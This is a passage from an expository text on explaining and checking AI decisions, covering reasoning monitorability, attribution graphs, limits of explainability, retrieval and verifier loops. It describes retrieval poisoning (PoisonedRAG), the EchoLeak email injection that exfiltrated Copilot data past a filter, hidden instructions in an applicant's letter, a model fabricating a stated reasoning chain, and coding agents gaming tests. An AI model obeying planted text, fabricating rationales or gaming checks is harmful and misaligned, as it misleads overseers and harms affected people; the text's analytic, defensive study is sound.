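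Some researchers therefore ask the less demanding question of whether a person or program reading the reasoning can detect a particular kind of behaviour, which they call monitorability. As Young reports, Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning can be very informative for this purpose even if it does not mirror the internal calculation. An auditor who reads the reasoning behind 10,000 drafts and catches half of those influenced by hidden instructions has done something useful, but has not helped the applicants in the other half. Monitorability can also decline, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 for its newest model.

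### Reasons for decisions the model did not make

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models only to justify decisions that had already been made. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. This produced 400 pairs of explanations across the five models.

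For each explanation, Veldanda also had the same model justify the opposite decision on identical facts. The models supplied those justifications too, except in four cases where technical errors occurred. None of these texts could describe what had produced the decision, because the model had not made it. The same is true when an office makes a decision some other way and then has a model write the reasons.

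Veldanda's main finding is that explanations differ by demographic group. The study compared them on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading difficulty, and found statistically significant differences on all eight. Qwen3 32B had the largest average gap in length between the two versions, at 74.0 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The test used the absolute difference within each pair, so a 110-word text and a 100-word text differ by 10, whichever group got the longer one. Any two texts that are not identical produce a positive number. Two names from the same group might well have produced significant differences too, but Veldanda describes no such comparison.

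The signed differences are more informative because they show which group received more. Explanations for Muslim applicants contained on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christian applicants, and explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men. Race was the largest comparison, with 145 pairs, and none of its five signed measures differed significantly. Across all groups, 4 of 25 signed comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The religious comparison is also based on only eight scenarios. The disparity may well be real, but the study gives no firm estimate of its size.

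Veldanda then told the two most uneven models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally fully to everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging or reading difficulty. However, when the decision was reversed, explanations had changed more for some people than for others, and the instructions reduced those differences by 78 to 95 percent. Veldanda concedes that this could mean more consistent reasoning or just equally generic text for everyone.

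Unequal explanations are a separate problem from unfaithful ones. An office could send every applicant an equally long, polite and detailed letter in which none of the reasons is true.

### Features and circuits

The other route is to study the network's internal activations rather than the model's own words. Activations are numbers, and each is hard to interpret individually because it usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore train an additional network to rewrite the activations as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature may respond to a recognisable subject, such as a particular city or the idea of a limit.

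Circuit tracing follows how these features affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and draw the result as a network of arrows called an attribution graph. They can then test part of the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For the applicant's file, a graph might show that a feature for "one child" had no effect on the refusal, or that a feature for commands responded to the planted sentence.

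This method can expose a false stated reason. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The fabrication was visible in the attribution graph but not in the text.

Such accounts have limited coverage. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and even then captured only part of the calculation. The graphs describe the additional network, which only approximates the original, so they leave unexplained whatever that network fails to reproduce. A specialist can need hours to analyse a short prompt, and a benefits file may run to thousands of tokens.

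In July 2026 Anthropic published work on verbalizable representations, internal states that a model can put into words. If researchers can identify such states reliably, they may be able to check a model's stated reason against the internal state it is supposed to report.

At present an attribution graph is useful mainly to the vendor's engineers. If they find that the model reacts to planted commands or ignores handwritten family details, they can retrain it or warn the office. A clerk can't produce a graph, especially if the vendor keeps the weights secret, and would struggle to read one. The applicant can't dispute a claim that a certain feature had a low activation in the way she can dispute a claim that she has no child.

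A clerk can, however, apply the logic of the cue test to a single file. If the model refuses in 18 of 20 runs with the suspicious sentence in the document and in 1 of 20 runs without it, the sentence very probably caused the refusal. The clerk can run this test without access to the model's internals, but must first suspect the sentence, and the model's own explanation may give no reason to suspect it.

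### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Better methods may extend both routes, but some researchers argue that they can never extend them far enough. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives this argument a mathematical form. It treats an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every possible input, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f and that people can understand. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao counts an explanation as understandable if K(g) is at most some limit k.

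The Complexity Gap Theorem says that an explanation much simpler than the system must be wrong somewhere:

$$K(g)<K(f)-c\;\Rightarrow\;\text{there is an input }x\text{ with } f(x)\neq g(x)$$

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the system. If g gave the same output as f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f. But K(f) is by definition the length of the shortest program for f, so no shorter program can compute f.

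The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that the explanation and the system differ on at least one input. Nobody can use it to decide whether a given explanation of a given LLM is too short, because no general method can calculate K. The number of weights gives only an upper limit on K.

Rao derives a trilemma from the theorem. No regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error. With unrestricted capabilities, K(f) can exceed whatever complexity people can grasp, so every understandable explanation contains some error. Regulators would have to limit the models, tolerate errors in explanations or give up on explanations that people can follow.

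The step from "some error" to "more than negligible error" is weak. Rao supports it with a bound on the worst-case error, the largest difference on any input. If the output is either "approve" or "refuse", one differing input among billions makes the worst-case error as large as possible, though the average error over the files the office receives may still be close to zero. The bound also does not rise as the model becomes more complex.

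Rao's result on random functions is about average error. If a table assigns yes or no to each of 1,000 inputs by coin toss, it has no pattern to summarise, so a short explanation must often be wrong. Rao overstates the result by claiming that even explanations almost as long as the whole table err on at least a quarter of the inputs. An explanation that lists 600 of the entries and gives "no" for the other 400 is wrong on only about 20 percent of the inputs. The claim does hold for much shorter explanations. However, an LLM is useful because its training data has patterns, so its behaviour is far from that of a random table.

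*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on Rao's paper, illustrates the point about averages with a model that classifies retinal scans. If a simple explanation differs from the model only for combinations of measurements that no human eye can have, no clinician will ever encounter the difference. The essay adds that this holds only while the inputs stay the same. A new group of patients may have measurements for which the explanation and the model differ, and an attacker may search for such measurements.

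A simple account of a model's usual behaviour is least reliable for its wrong decisions, which are the ones people most need explained. Suppose the decisions of the benefits office's model match the written income rule in 9,990 of 10,000 applications. As an explanation of the model, the rule is short and has an average error of 0.1 percent. Under the rule, however, an applicant with one child and an income of 1,750 euros qualifies, and the model refused her. The rule therefore cannot explain her refusal or the other nine decisions that depart from it.

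Rao accepts that an explanation of one region of inputs can be much simpler than one of the whole, and he proves that the best local error is on average no larger than the best global error. However, his definition has a problem when the region shrinks to a single input. For the applicant's file alone, the function that always outputs "refuse" is extremely simple and agrees perfectly with the model, but she learns nothing from it. Two functions can also agree on every input and reach their outputs by different steps. Rao's error therefore measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output, but not whether it is faithful, which depends on whether it describes what produced that output.

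Rao's theorem rules out a short account that matches the model on every possible input. Article 13 of the AI Act does not require such an account, although Rao suggests that the article may demand something contradictory. The right to an explanation of an individual decision is even further from what the theorem rules out.

### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claims to reach a stronger conclusion than Rao. He compares LLMs with expert systems, 1980s programs for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge as if-then rules.

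1. Assume that someone can fully explain an LLM.
2. There is then a set of human-readable rules that completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the LLM can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of an LLM are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

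Steps 3 and 4 use "expert system" in different senses. The rule collections people managed to write by hand were weaker than LLMs, but this does not show that every possible set of rules would be. An LLM's own program is a long list of explicit instructions to multiply and add certain numbers, and a person can read each one. If that list counts as an expert system, some expert systems are as capable as LLMs and step 4 is false. If it does not count because nobody could take in billions of instructions, "human-readable" has to mean "short", and the argument becomes a less precise version of Rao's.

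Cheng replies with the old Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the width of the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and many other things that all affect one another. He argues that such knowledge is continuous, so no list of separate rules could express it even in principle. This may be true of a butcher's knowledge, but a language model runs on digital computers with numbers of limited precision, so a complete description in separate steps does exist, although it is far too long to be useful.

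The conclusion is also stronger than the premises could support. Even if no set of rules covered everything an LLM can do, some of its valuable abilities could still follow rules. Comparing 1,750 with 1,800, for example, is useful and easy to state as a rule. A model's tendency to recall last year's supplement may be hard to explain, but it has no value.

Cheng cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that LLMs cannot explain themselves. Under that theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. This does not prevent a program from reporting which data led to a particular output, as ordinary software often does. Cheng also argues that any larger system used to explain an LLM would itself need explaining. But a person can check an explanation without understanding the system that produced it. If a larger model attributes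 the output to the planted sentence, the clerk can delete that sentence and run the file again to see whether the output changes.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues for a similar limit from an engineering perspective. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that it works in those 120 cases, because no theory connects them to the rest. He thinks the same is true of a neural network, since a theory of it would be a catalogue of billions of weights.

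Parts of a long catalogue can still have shorter descriptions, and circuit tracing has found some. Tests also support stronger conclusions than Worden allows. If the office checks 3,000 randomly chosen files and finds no error, it can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate for similar files is below about 0.1 percent. But this result does not protect against an attacker who looks for unusual files, or explain any single decision.

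Both Cheng and Worden argue about a model's whole behaviour. In Cheng's second step, "fully explained" means explained on all inputs, and he accepts that local causal understanding is possible and worth having. But the applicant is asking about only one input. An accountant can tell a client why her refund is 200 euros smaller this year without describing how the tax code affects every possible taxpayer. Similarly, the office could tell the applicant which income, number of children and limit led to the refusal, and which change would have reversed it.

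None of the arguments from principle rules out such an account. The difficulty with a bare model is showing that the account is true, because the model can write it whether or not it used those figures. The office would have a better basis if a written rule had produced the decision and a log had recorded the figures used.

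## Retrieval: answering from supplied documents

Ordinary software can search the office's rules for the passage on the child supplement and put it in the context window with the applicant's details, so the office does not have to rely on the model's memory. The model reads that the supplement is 400 euros, computes a limit of 1,800 euros and drafts an approval. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A chatbot's web search works in much the same way, with the internet as the document collection. In this section, "hallucination" covers both false statements and statements that the retrieved documents do not support.

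### From a folder of documents to a cited answer

Most collections are too large for the context window, so software first splits the documents into passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, used passages of 100 tokens and put the title of the source page in front of each. A badly placed cut can separate a figure from its conditions. If one passage ends with "the supplement is 300 euros per child" and the next begins with "this amount applies until 31 December", the first passage on its own still looks like a current rule after that date. If nobody has added the rule that replaces it to the collection, no later step can find the new rule.

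An encoder, usually a smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a row of numbers. Its training gives texts about similar subjects similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with the passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage T_i for a question Q as

$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

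Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, which can be the same network. A common choice for Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors in real systems have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question's vector is (1, 2), a passage with vector (2, 3) scores about 0.99 and one with vector (3, 1) about 0.71, so the system ranks the first passage higher.

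The model receives only the few highest-ranked passages. In the setup of Wallat and colleagues, a keyword search picked 30 passages, a slower neural method reordered them, and the model received the top five. Such methods score whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true or still in force. Last year's leaflet may differ from this year's only in a date and an amount, so it can easily rank first. Software can filter out expired rules if someone has recorded their dates.

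Some questions can only be answered from several passages. Simoni and Saracino, in *Cybersecurity with LLMs and RAGs*, give the example of asking how Carberp differs from Rovnix, when there may be no single passage that covers both pieces of malware. They suggest that the software also search for each name separately. The same problem arises in a benefits decision, where the basic limit, the supplement and the number of children may be in three different documents.

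Once the software has pasted the passages into the prompt, the result depends on the model alone, which can ignore a passage or misread it. In *SECURE*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) gave seven models the public record of a flaw in PyMySQL, a database tool. According to the record, the flaw was in the handling of keys, which are the labels in a data file. All seven models accepted a statement that the problem was with the values stored under those labels.

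The last step attaches citations. Either the model writes the number of a passage after each statement, or a separate program looks for matching passages once the answer is finished.

### Legal research and software vulnerabilities

In *Hallucination-Free?*, an early Stanford test of commercial products, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put about 200 legal questions to research tools that search large legal databases. Some vendors had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of answers, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. One tool described an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had already overruled. The products may not have used GPT-4 in the same way, so the difference does not isolate the effect of retrieval, and all of them have changed since.

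Vulnerability records are a good test case because a factual error about them can cause a security failure. The public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known software flaw a number, such as CVE-2019-15949. Apart from the year, the number contains no information about the flaw, so a model has to memorise which flaw each number refers to. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) warns that invented records can lead analysts to install the wrong patch or investigate threats that do not exist, and that attackers might deliberately provoke such errors.

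Simoni and Saracino asked GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, 50 questions about CVE records without retrieval. GPT-4 identified 50 percent correctly and Mixtral 51 percent. (A score of 51 percent on 50 questions is possible only if some answers earned partial credit.) GPT-4 placed CVE-2019-15949 in phpMyAdmin, a database tool, although it affects Nagios XI, which monitors computer networks. With web search, GPT-4 described the flaw correctly, but one example can't show how much search improves accuracy overall. *MoRSE* (2024) reports that a retrieval system built for cybersecurity beat several general models by more than 10 percent on 300 CVE questions, but the test compared different systems rather than one model with and without retrieval.

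Bhusal and colleagues tested the models on the same 466 true-or-false statements with and without the record. Every statement concerned a flaw published after the models' training data ended, so a model without the record should have declined to answer.

| Model | Correct with the record | Declined without it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 8.4% |

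The columns measure different abilities, so the difference between them is meaningless, but they show that the record helped most where a model would otherwise have guessed. ChatGPT-3.5 answered more than nine in ten statements without the record, and it judged almost four in five correctly when given the record. Even ChatGPT-4 misjudged about one in eight with the right record. A real system would also make search errors. These models are old, and current ones probably read such records better.

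### The same model with and without search

More recent studies compare the same model with and without web search. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) includes looking up hazardous cargo in an official list. *PanCanBench* (2026) covers questions about pancreatic cancer, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tests numerical estimates on subjects such as health and pay.

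| Task | Model | Effect of web search |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods lookup | Three small commercial models | 25 points better on average |
| Dangerous goods lookup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 points better, at 538 times the cost |
| Pancreatic cancer | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No significant change |
| Numerical estimates | GPT-5.2 | Median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, not significant |
| Numerical estimates | Claude Sonnet | Median error rose by 140% |
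| Numerical estimates | Gemini Pro | Median error rose by 77% |

The estimation experiment was preliminary, with 25 questions per dataset. *PanCanBench* also found that searching can lead a model to leave out good content. One model correctly described the phases of a clinical trial from memory but omitted them when it searched.

A simple calculation explains why the results differ so much. Suppose a model gets a share a of questions right from memory. Search corrects a share g of its errors and spoils a share h of its correct answers. Its accuracy with search is then

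$$a(1-h)+(1-a)g$$

If retrieval corrects 60 percent of a model's wrong answers (g) and spoils 5 percent of its right ones (h), a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy rises to 77.5 percent. One that starts at 95 percent falls to about 93 percent, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found part of this pattern in tests of how well models detect and correct hallucinations. Search helped throughout, but the strongest models gained little, and weaker models with search could still trail the best models without it.

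The value of a retrieval test also depends on how many of its questions the model can answer without searching. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting and without search correctly answered 69 percent of the questions in HotpotQA, a well-known test, but 2 percent of those in BrowseComp-Plus. A high HotpotQA score with search is therefore weak evidence that the search works well.

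The dangerous goods result is the most relevant one for the benefits office. The supplement is a single figure in an official document, it changes, and nobody can work it out from general knowledge. Retrieval helps much less with questions of judgment that no document answers directly.

### A correct citation can name the wrong source

A clerk who sees a rule cited after "the supplement is 400 euros" will assume that the rule supports the statement and that the model took the figure from it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the passage also helped to cause the statement. A model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite any passage that supports it, which they call post-rationalisation.

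To detect it, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model Cohere trained for retrieval. They added each phrase to a different passage and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases if that passage came from an unrelated document, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

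Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that the test lacked a control. Some passages would have got a citation anyway, so they subtract that rate:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cited}\mid\text{phrase planted})-P(\text{cited}\mid\text{no phrase planted})$$

In their own experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, passages that the answer had already cited elsewhere kept a citation in 79 to 90 percent of cases after planting. Without planting, the rate was 100 percent, because the researchers had selected these passages for having a citation. The high raw rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of the planted words, and the 55 percent for Command R+ may have a similar problem. For passages the answer had not cited, the rate without planting was zero. Four planted words attracted the citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three Wikipedia-based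 question sets and in 3 percent on a set based on other web pages.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. They acknowledge that citing the summary could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since it now contained those words. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the original model.

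In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) avoid much of this ambiguity by replacing a figure, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original figure must have got it from memory. This happened in 1.2 percent of decidable cases for the smallest of six open models and in 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen family, the rate tended to rise with size, up to 13.3 percent at 14 billion parameters. But the rates depend on the test. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 4.6 percent when the false date was a few years off to 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the claims they had made from memory.

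The usual safeguard is a verifier that tests whether the cited passage supports the statement. *VeriCite* (2025) found that removing such a check badly damaged citation quality but hardly affected the correctness of answers. Abbas and colleagues report that a check of this kind could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They consider the problem structural because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. This holds in normal use, where memory and passage usually match, but it does not explain their own result, since the checker missed edited passages that contradicted the remembered figure. A program that compared the dates would have caught many of those cases, so the failure was partly due to the checker.

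Work on model internals suggests why a model's citation can fail to match its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) copied internal activations between runs of Llama 3.1 8B with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, while the model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering, though they studied only one small model on simple questions.

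A model can cite the right passage but answer from memory. This does not matter to a clerk who opens the rule and reads "400 euros", because she has verified that the statement is true. But if the rule changes and the office updates its collection, the model may keep writing 400 in its drafts. The clerk can check for this by changing the figure to 410 in a test copy and running the file again.

### Planted documents

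Retrieval also lets anyone who can write to the document collection influence the answer. Zou and colleagues studied an attacker who can add a few texts but can neither read the rest of the collection nor query the model. Each text must resemble the target question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the attack produced the chosen false answer for 97 percent of the target questions on one dataset. Rewording the question and filtering out unnatural text did not protect sufficiently against it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one text per question.

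A large collection offers little protection because the system retrieves only the passages closest to the question. The 97 percent figure comes from tests of 2023 and 2024 models on questions the attacker picked in advance. It also depends on outsiders being able to add texts, which is realistic for the web or Wikipedia but much less so for a rule collection that only a few officials can edit.

These texts contain false information but no commands, like the invented qualifications in the CV study that Barach reported. Training a model to ignore planted instructions therefore does not protect it from them, and the low injection rates in 2026 system cards do not measure this risk.

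The citation experiments of 2026 also bear on security. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B could give the original figure without documents for 220 claims, but followed the altered passage for 191 of them, or 87 percent. Because the model tends to follow documents over what it memorized, the office can correct an outdated supplement, but a forged document can also replace a correct one. The 14-billion-parameter model responded better in about a quarter of cases, giving both the passage's figure and the memorized one and flagging that the source seemed wrong. Khan and Bhuyan's result suggests that someone may also attract the citation, without changing the answer, by copying a few words of a likely answer onto their own page.

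### EchoLeak

In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their company's emails, files and chats. An outsider could email an employee instructions worded as if for a human reader, which helped the email get past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the system could retrieve the email along with confidential material, even if the employee had never opened the email. The instructions could then make the model put some of that material in a web address, which the application would contact automatically while displaying the answer.

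Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. Aim Labs' demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not that criminals used it. Retrieval put the outsider's email and the confidential files in the same prompt. The employee was allowed to read both, so the access rights on the documents were not the weak point.

### Two documents in the applicant's case

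Suppose the benefits assistant searches the office's rules and the applicant's uploads together. A search for her income, children and limit finds the current 400-euro rule and her payslip. It also finds her letter with the hidden instruction, because the letter mentions her child and income.

Retrieval improves factuality considerably because the office can correct the supplement for every future case by editing one entry. An error in that entry would also affect every family with children, whereas a model relying on faulty memory might give the wrong amount only in some drafts. The office therefore needs someone responsible for keeping the entry current, but a consistent error is easier to notice and trace than an occasional one.

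Each source that outsiders can write to makes the system less secure. The office can keep the rules in a separate collection that applicants cannot change, so that nobody can upload a forged supplement as an official rule. It cannot exclude the applicant's letter, because the assistant's job is to read her documents. Retrieving the correct rule does not stop the model from following an instruction in the letter, so the system has to restrict what the model can do in order to limit the damage if it obeys.

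Retrieval improves explainability in one respect, because the applicant can read the cited rule and object if the office has applied the wrong one. She could not do this with a figure from the model's memory. But if the hidden instruction causes a refusal, the letter may still cite the 400-euro rule correctly, even though that rule had nothing to do with the decision.

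## Verification: checking answers with rules, solvers and proofs

A letter can cite the 400-euro supplement correctly and still refuse an applicant who qualifies for it. Software can catch this error by applying the rule itself and comparing the result with the model's draft. In this arrangement, which engineers call generate-and-check, the model proposes an answer, a verifier accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection.

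Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, describes the loop formally for systems that write software. His verifier, which he calls a guard, takes an output a and its context C and returns a verdict with a message:

$$G(a,C)=(\text{accept or reject},\ \text{feedback})$$

After a rejection, the software adds the failed output and the message to the model's context and repeats the step. After an acceptance, it clears the messages and moves on. A limit on retries ensures that the loop ends, though possibly without an answer. Thompson tried this on three programming tasks with 13 small models. Among the models that could follow instructions well enough, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, with 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation. The 66-point gain is the best result from a narrow test, but it shows that a model can improve a lot with feedback from a program about its errors.

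### What each kind of verifier guarantees

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second language model | It found no fault | Anything, especially errors both models tend to make |
| Tests | The output works in the cases tried | Every other case |
| Rule engine or solver | The conclusion follows from the encoded rules and facts | The rules and the facts |
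| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people think it means |

A second language model is the easiest verifier to add, because it can read any text and needs no formal rules, but it is also the weakest. Two models trained on much the same web pages are likely to reproduce the same outdated information, and a sentence planted in a file may mislead both if both read it. The second model's task is also harder than spotting random mistakes, because the first model's false statements tend to be ones that look plausible to a language model.

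*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was bad at finding colourings and no better at checking them. Reviewing its own attempts made its results worse, because it failed to recognise some correct colourings and went on to wrong ones. Newer models probably check better, but their verdicts are still not guaranteed to be correct.

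Using several models helps only with errors they do not share. *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* (Gaur and Sheth, 2023) proposes a group of models that compensate for one another's weaknesses, guided by outside knowledge such as clinical guidelines. When Gaur and Sheth reworded a question about panic attacks, GPT-3.5 gave an unacceptable reply in 6 of 20 runs. The verdict of a model used as a judge may also depend on wording.

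Tests compare what an output does with known results. A program that calculates benefits correctly for 50 sample families may still fail for a family with six children. Thompson adds that coding agents sometimes game the tests by writing programs that pass without doing the job.

A rule engine applies written rules to given facts. A solver can search for values that satisfy a set of conditions and report when none exist. If the software has no bugs, its conclusions follow from what people put into it.

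A proof checker such as Lean takes a mathematical statement and a complete proof, both written in a formal language, and checks whether every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The checker doesn't have to find the proof, so the part of it that people need to trust can be small. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

### How much a checker improves the answers

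Suppose 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong, and a checker rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones. If e is the share of wrong answers, c the share of them that the checker catches and r the share of right answers that it rejects, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-r)}=\frac{0.05\times0.10}{0.05\times0.10+0.95\times0.98}\approx0.005$$

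Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are wrong. The checker passes 50 of those and 9,310 right ones, so the error rate falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent among the answers that pass. It rejects the other 640, of which 190 were right, so a clerk who reviews the rejected drafts will find nothing wrong with about three in ten.

A second checker with the same rates would reduce the 50 remaining errors to 5 if its misses were independent of the first checker's. If the second checker is a similar language model that misses the same errors, all 50 remain.

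Retries can undo much of the gain. Suppose the 500 wrong answers come from files that the model never gets right, and each new attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of being accepted. After ten attempts, the checker will have accepted a wrong answer for 65 percent of these files. It will also have accepted nearly all the right answers by then, so about 3.3 percent of accepted answers are wrong. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer avoids this problem, but an office that uses a fallible one should send a file to a clerk after a few rejections.

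### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues build their design, LLM-Modulo, around verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. They apply it mainly to planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal.

1. The user states the problem, and the model helps to fill in missing details.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. The model also converts the plan into the formats that the verifiers, called critics, can read.
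4. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action is possible at that moment and stays within the budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can themselves be language models.
5. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan.

A critic can reject a plan without explanation, name one error, list all errors or suggest a repair. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because it takes too much time, and because someone who prompts until the answer looks right may unintentionally supply the answer. Instead, experts help write the rules of a subject once, using drafts from the model, and users clarify each problem once.

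A system like this is *sound* if every plan it returns is correct, which depends only on the hard critics. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, which depends on what the model proposes. In Blocks World, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, GPT-4 alone solved about 35 percent of the problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker called VAL, it solved 82 percent, and 70 percent in a puzzle about deliveries. When the researchers gave the blocks and actions misleading names, success stayed at about 10 percent even with the checker, although such renaming does not affect conventional planning programs. The few plans the system returned were still correct, because VAL had accepted them.

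In a travel-planning test, the best earlier methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 0.7 percent of cases. Adding critics raised the success rate about sixfold, but only to about 4 percent.

These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. The paper also claims that language models cannot plan or reason by themselves and mostly retrieve approximate versions of what they have seen. This claim is hard to defend after the mathematical proofs that models produced in 2026, but the guarantee does not depend on it, because a sound critic protects the user whether the model is weak or strong.

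Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a conventional solver can handle a problem, the solver may use orders of magnitude less computing power than a language model in a loop. This applies to the benefits office, where a few lines of ordinary code can compare an income with a limit, and the office needs the model only to read the documents.

### Explicit knowledge and its price

A critic can only use knowledge that someone has put into a form a program can compute with. Lenat and Marcus argue that trustworthy AI needs a large body of such knowledge and an inference engine that derives what follows from it. In one of their examples, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program has to determine whether the person is smiling. It has rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The engine assumes that the person is not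 smiling, combines the rules step by step until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the person is smiling. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can inspect each step and find any faulty rule. Lenat and Marcus add that such rules hold only by default, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

They model this approach on Cyc, which Lenat's company had been building for four decades. Cyc contains tens of millions of handwritten rules and took about 2,000 person-years to build.

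Lenat and Marcus also acknowledge that a general inference engine runs much too slowly if its logic is expressive enough for everything people say in English. Most symbolic systems therefore use a simpler logic, which cannot represent a sentence such as "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to attack". Cyc keeps the expressive logic and relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one type of problem, such as working out whether one place lies inside another. The team switched off Cyc's general theorem prover, which had been the last resort, after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc thus gained speed by giving up any assurance that it will find every conclusion its rules support. Lenat and Marcus give examples of what Cyc can do, but they do not report how often its answers are right.

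Cyc's cost illustrates the classic objection to symbolic AI. The rules of 1980s expert systems were expensive to write and update, and they failed in situations nobody had foreseen.

Supporters of hybrid systems reply that a language model can now do the translating. Kambhampati and colleagues write that it effectively replaces the "knowledge engineer", provided that people check its drafts. Lenat and Marcus had the same idea and described a trial in which GPT-3 translated into Cyc's language a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object, used several wrong terms and left out "you". They thought that correcting such drafts might still take less work than starting from nothing. Current models surely translate better. Reducing this work is a good answer to the complaint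 about cost, but it does less about brittleness, because a rule that omits an unforeseen case is incomplete whoever wrote it.

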